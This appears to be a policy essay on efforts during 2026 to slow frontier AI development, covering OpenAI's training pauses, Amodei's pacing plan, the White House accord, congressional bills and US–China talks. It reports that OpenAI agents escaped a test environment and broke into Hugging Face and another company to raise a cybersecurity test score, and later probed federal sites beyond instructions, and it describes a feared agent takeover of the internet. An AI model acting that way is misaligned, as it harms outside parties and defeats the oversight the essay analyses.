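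The June proposal is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions either way, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires no sacrifice until everyone else agrees. The proposal did identify a real obstacle, since no company could yet prove to its rivals that it had stopped.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might also prevent a coordinated pause. The law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and a court might not care that the companies' motive was safety. A government could remove the problem by ordering the pause itself or by exempting safety agreements, but the companies could not do so alone.

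### The Hugging Face break-in as a warning shot

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were apparently trying to improve their score on a test of their cybersecurity skills. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so the incident is close to what people mean by a *warning shot*. It is therefore a test of the argument that such incidents will persuade developers and governments to agree on a rule.

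The breach changed what people were willing to say. Altman, who had long advocated fast development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

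AI workers signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing development. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

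OpenAI stopped some training after the incident and gave details on 18 August, which Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller runs continued. Another reason for the slowdown was that tests suggested its next model, Astra, might have "critical" abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pausing development at that level until it has better controls.

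OpenAI paused training again in late September. It had just disclosed several incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. The incidents dated from the summer, so they do not show that the safeguards it had added in August failed.

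OpenAI's pauses are the clearest case on record of a developer slowing down. They were also short. Two weeks is less than 3% of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's baseline. OpenAI announced a large set of new products three days after reporting its second pause, and by mid-November Epoch AI was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. No other company is known to have stopped training because of the incident at OpenAI, although Amodei argued that each should act as if it had been its own.

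The warning shot therefore persuaded many people that AI was dangerous, and the company responsible held back for a while, but no common rule followed. Some of the persuasion happened before July. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, and in June it made its proposal. A worse incident might have a stronger effect. Amodei says this one is easy to dismiss because it did so little damage, which is what critics of the warning-shot argument expected.

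### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to start slowing AI progress immediately. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

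His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
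3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the last two steps could limit speed, and Anthropic could not take either alone. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm that it is, without halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are an excellent source of evidence about alignment. Bostrom makes a similar argument for saving a pause until late in AI development.

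Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything, so his endorsement does not refute Giansiracusa's claim in June that Musk would never slow down. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

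In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but argues that companies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because governments can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, even though he was worried enough to write his essay.

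Karpf is right about penalties, but evaluators could be useful even without them. They could tell companies early how fast a rival is moving, and in Fudenberg and Koh's race model this early news sustains restraint. This would work only if companies let evaluators publish that information, and METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic is not an encouraging precedent.

### The White House accord

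On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

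| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The teams that train and deploy models | Monitor capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
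| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all the others and make sure the company fixes problems |

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which is why Gan concluded that the accord would not slow the race. An auditor who found a serious fault might cause a delay, but the company would decide how long to spend on it.

The checks are voluntary too. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Some state laws already impose similar duties with penalties.

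The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that they disagreed about what came next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

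The accord's main achievement may be that five competing developers and the largest supplier of AI chips all signed it, although no Chinese company did. Having the signatories in one agreement would make it easier to add a speed limit later.

### Bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

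| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Could the government limit how fast capabilities grow? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No, though approval could delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican supporter) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for harm that models do to others without being told to | Yes |

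The difference between blocking a release and limiting growth matters because companies use new models internally first. Under the MONITOR Act, a company waiting for approval could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. If takeoff is fast because of AI-driven research, a rule on releases could widen the gap between public models and the most advanced internal ones without slowing development.

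Only the SAFE AI Act addresses this, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher would probably already exist by then, according to Lifland and colleagues' forecast, so the first legal limit on speed might come after the period when it was most needed.

Amodei also moved towards a limit on speed in his second essay on pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in legislation. Three are checks: risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

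The government has already delayed some models without new laws. Nolan reports that the order that led Anthropic to turn off its two best models kept them offline for several weeks. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These orders bound the companies immediately, which no voluntary agreement has done, but they restricted who could use finished models, not training. There were also few published rules for issuing them, so a company could not easily predict what would trigger another order.

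### The United States and China

Before 2026, the United States and China had agreed on little beyond general principles, and none of their agreements restricted the development of AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

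Trump and Xi went slightly further at a summit in Washington in September 2026. The two countries agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

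An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, and could help both countries build the habit of sharing information, which any inspection scheme would need. Such a channel is still very far from the treaty Plan A proposes. That same week, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there.

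American limits on exports of advanced chips to China both raise and lower the chances of a deal. Anthropic argues in an essay on what the AI contest might look like in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in compute keeps them ahead. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a block on sales of the most advanced chips to China. A bigger lead gives American companies more time to slow down before China catches up. It may also give China a reason to accept a common limit, as it does in Plan A.

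But China could equally see a slowdown offered alongside export limits as an attempt to keep it behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the widespread belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Two governments that believe this will each expect the other to cheat on a slowdown. Export limits also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and inspectors would find it harder to count chips from a supply chain they had never seen.

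The Toda Peace Institute makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan to begin with a coalition of democracies. Excluded countries have less reason to accept rules they did not help write, and the institute thinks risks as large as those Amodei describes call for a process at the United Nations. Starting with democracies is faster, though, and almost all the leading developers are based in one.

### The arguments against slowing down

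#### Losing the lead to China

The most common objection to the United States slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they learn from American models. *America First* suggests that the United States might even be able to set the pace by itself, because it is the only country that can produce a frontier model.

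Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, as Second Thoughts estimated in May, and American developers drop to half speed. The table shows what happens if progress is otherwise steady.

| Chinese developers' speed, compared with before | Time until they catch up | Delay in American progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 16 months | 8 months |
| Three quarters | 32 months | 16 months |
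| Half | Never | No limit |

If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, the United States could not gain even one extra year without losing its lead. To gain the one to two years that Amodei wants, the slowdown would have to reduce Chinese developers' speed by between a sixth and a third. Nobody knows whether it would, because nobody has measured how much they depend on American models. Axios reports that Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. If many good models are already public, a later slowdown would be less effective.

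#### Lost benefits

Slower development would also delay the benefits of AI, a concern Amodei takes seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a slowdown delayed every cure by a year, many people who might have lived would die.

However, delaying frontier models by a year would probably delay most cures by less than a year. Favaro and Clark note that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and many laboratories already have a backlog of ideas to test. Existing models would also remain available. The objection is stronger against a long pause than against the year or two Amodei proposes.

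Axios estimates that about 40% of the value of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that these shares make up a third of Americans' wealth. A slowdown that lowered those expectations could cost investors a lot of money, which gives many voters and politicians a reason to oppose it even if they agree that AI is dangerous.

#### Promises that nobody can check

A pause that only honest companies observe would help dishonest ones. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside companies before anyone agrees to limits, so that a way to check compliance already exists. This could work for companies that accept evaluators voluntarily or because their governments require it. It would do nothing about a secret project in another country, which inspectors would have to find through its chips and electricity use.

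#### Doubts about the danger

Some people question whether a slowdown is necessary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI companies are moving quickly towards automating their research, but are less sure how much this will speed up AI progress. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if progress did not accelerate. The evidence for acceleration has grown since the summer, but it comes mostly from one company, so governments that want to act under uncertainty have good reason to start with such policies. These may not include a speed limit, which would have serious drawbacks if the danger turned out to be small.

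### Calls for a pause after November

METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown in an essay eight weeks earlier. This does not prove that he was insincere, because METR's assessment ended less than seven weeks after the essay, too soon to show whether Anthropic had begun to slow down. But it suggests that a company can sincerely want a slowdown and still accelerate as long as its competitors do.

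The report led some people to ask for more than pacing. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano called in an interview that month for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, which gives him formal influence over a leading developer. Lifland and colleagues also wanted an industry-wide pause. Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if companies built it in 2027.

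Like the 2023 letter, these calls ask for a real stop. The letter specified six months, whereas Christiano's pause would end only when safety had improved enough. That condition makes better use of the time, but somebody has to decide when it is met, and companies that have stopped earning from new models will want that decision made early. By early December, no company or government had agreed to such a pause.

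### What a short record can show

The table gives the time between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident and each of the main responses.

| Response | Days after disclosure | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | At most 9 | Slowed part of one company's work for weeks |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | 7 | None, but asked for the means to slow down |
| Amodei's essay | 53 | None yet, but proposed limits |
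| US–China agreement on an incident channel | 67 | None |
| White House accord | 70 | None |
| Draft of the SAFE AI Act | At most 136 | None yet, but would allow limits |

Companies and governments can agree on something within a few months. The accord took ten weeks from the disclosure, much less time than any of the state laws, and brought together executives who are fierce rivals. They managed this partly because it required so little of them. In the race models, the measure that changes the outcome is a speed limit, which is also the one each company has most reason to resist.

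Developers and governments could still agree to a limit. The record covers only about six months of serious effort, one American president and one well-known incident in which nobody was hurt. In 2023, no leading company accepted even a six-month pause. By December 2026, one had paused parts of its training twice, the head of another had asked for a legal speed limit, and a draft bill would allow such a limit. Opinion has moved a long way, and a worse incident or a different government could move it further.

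A change of opinion is not good evidence that companies would obey a limit either. No statement so far has required its signatories to slow down, and people often support a rule in general but oppose it once they see what they would lose. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, because the company gave up training time. But it was responding to faults in its own systems that it would have had to fix anyway, and it decided itself when to resume.

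Outsiders also have few ways to tell whether a company has slowed down. METR has measured the pace of progress from inside only one developer, and the account of OpenAI's pauses comes from the company itself. If evaluators gained similar access to all the companies that signed the accord, they could measure each company's pace every few months. They could then easily identify a company that claimed to be slowing down while its models improved faster than ever, and its rivals would know whether holding back was putting them at a disadvantage.
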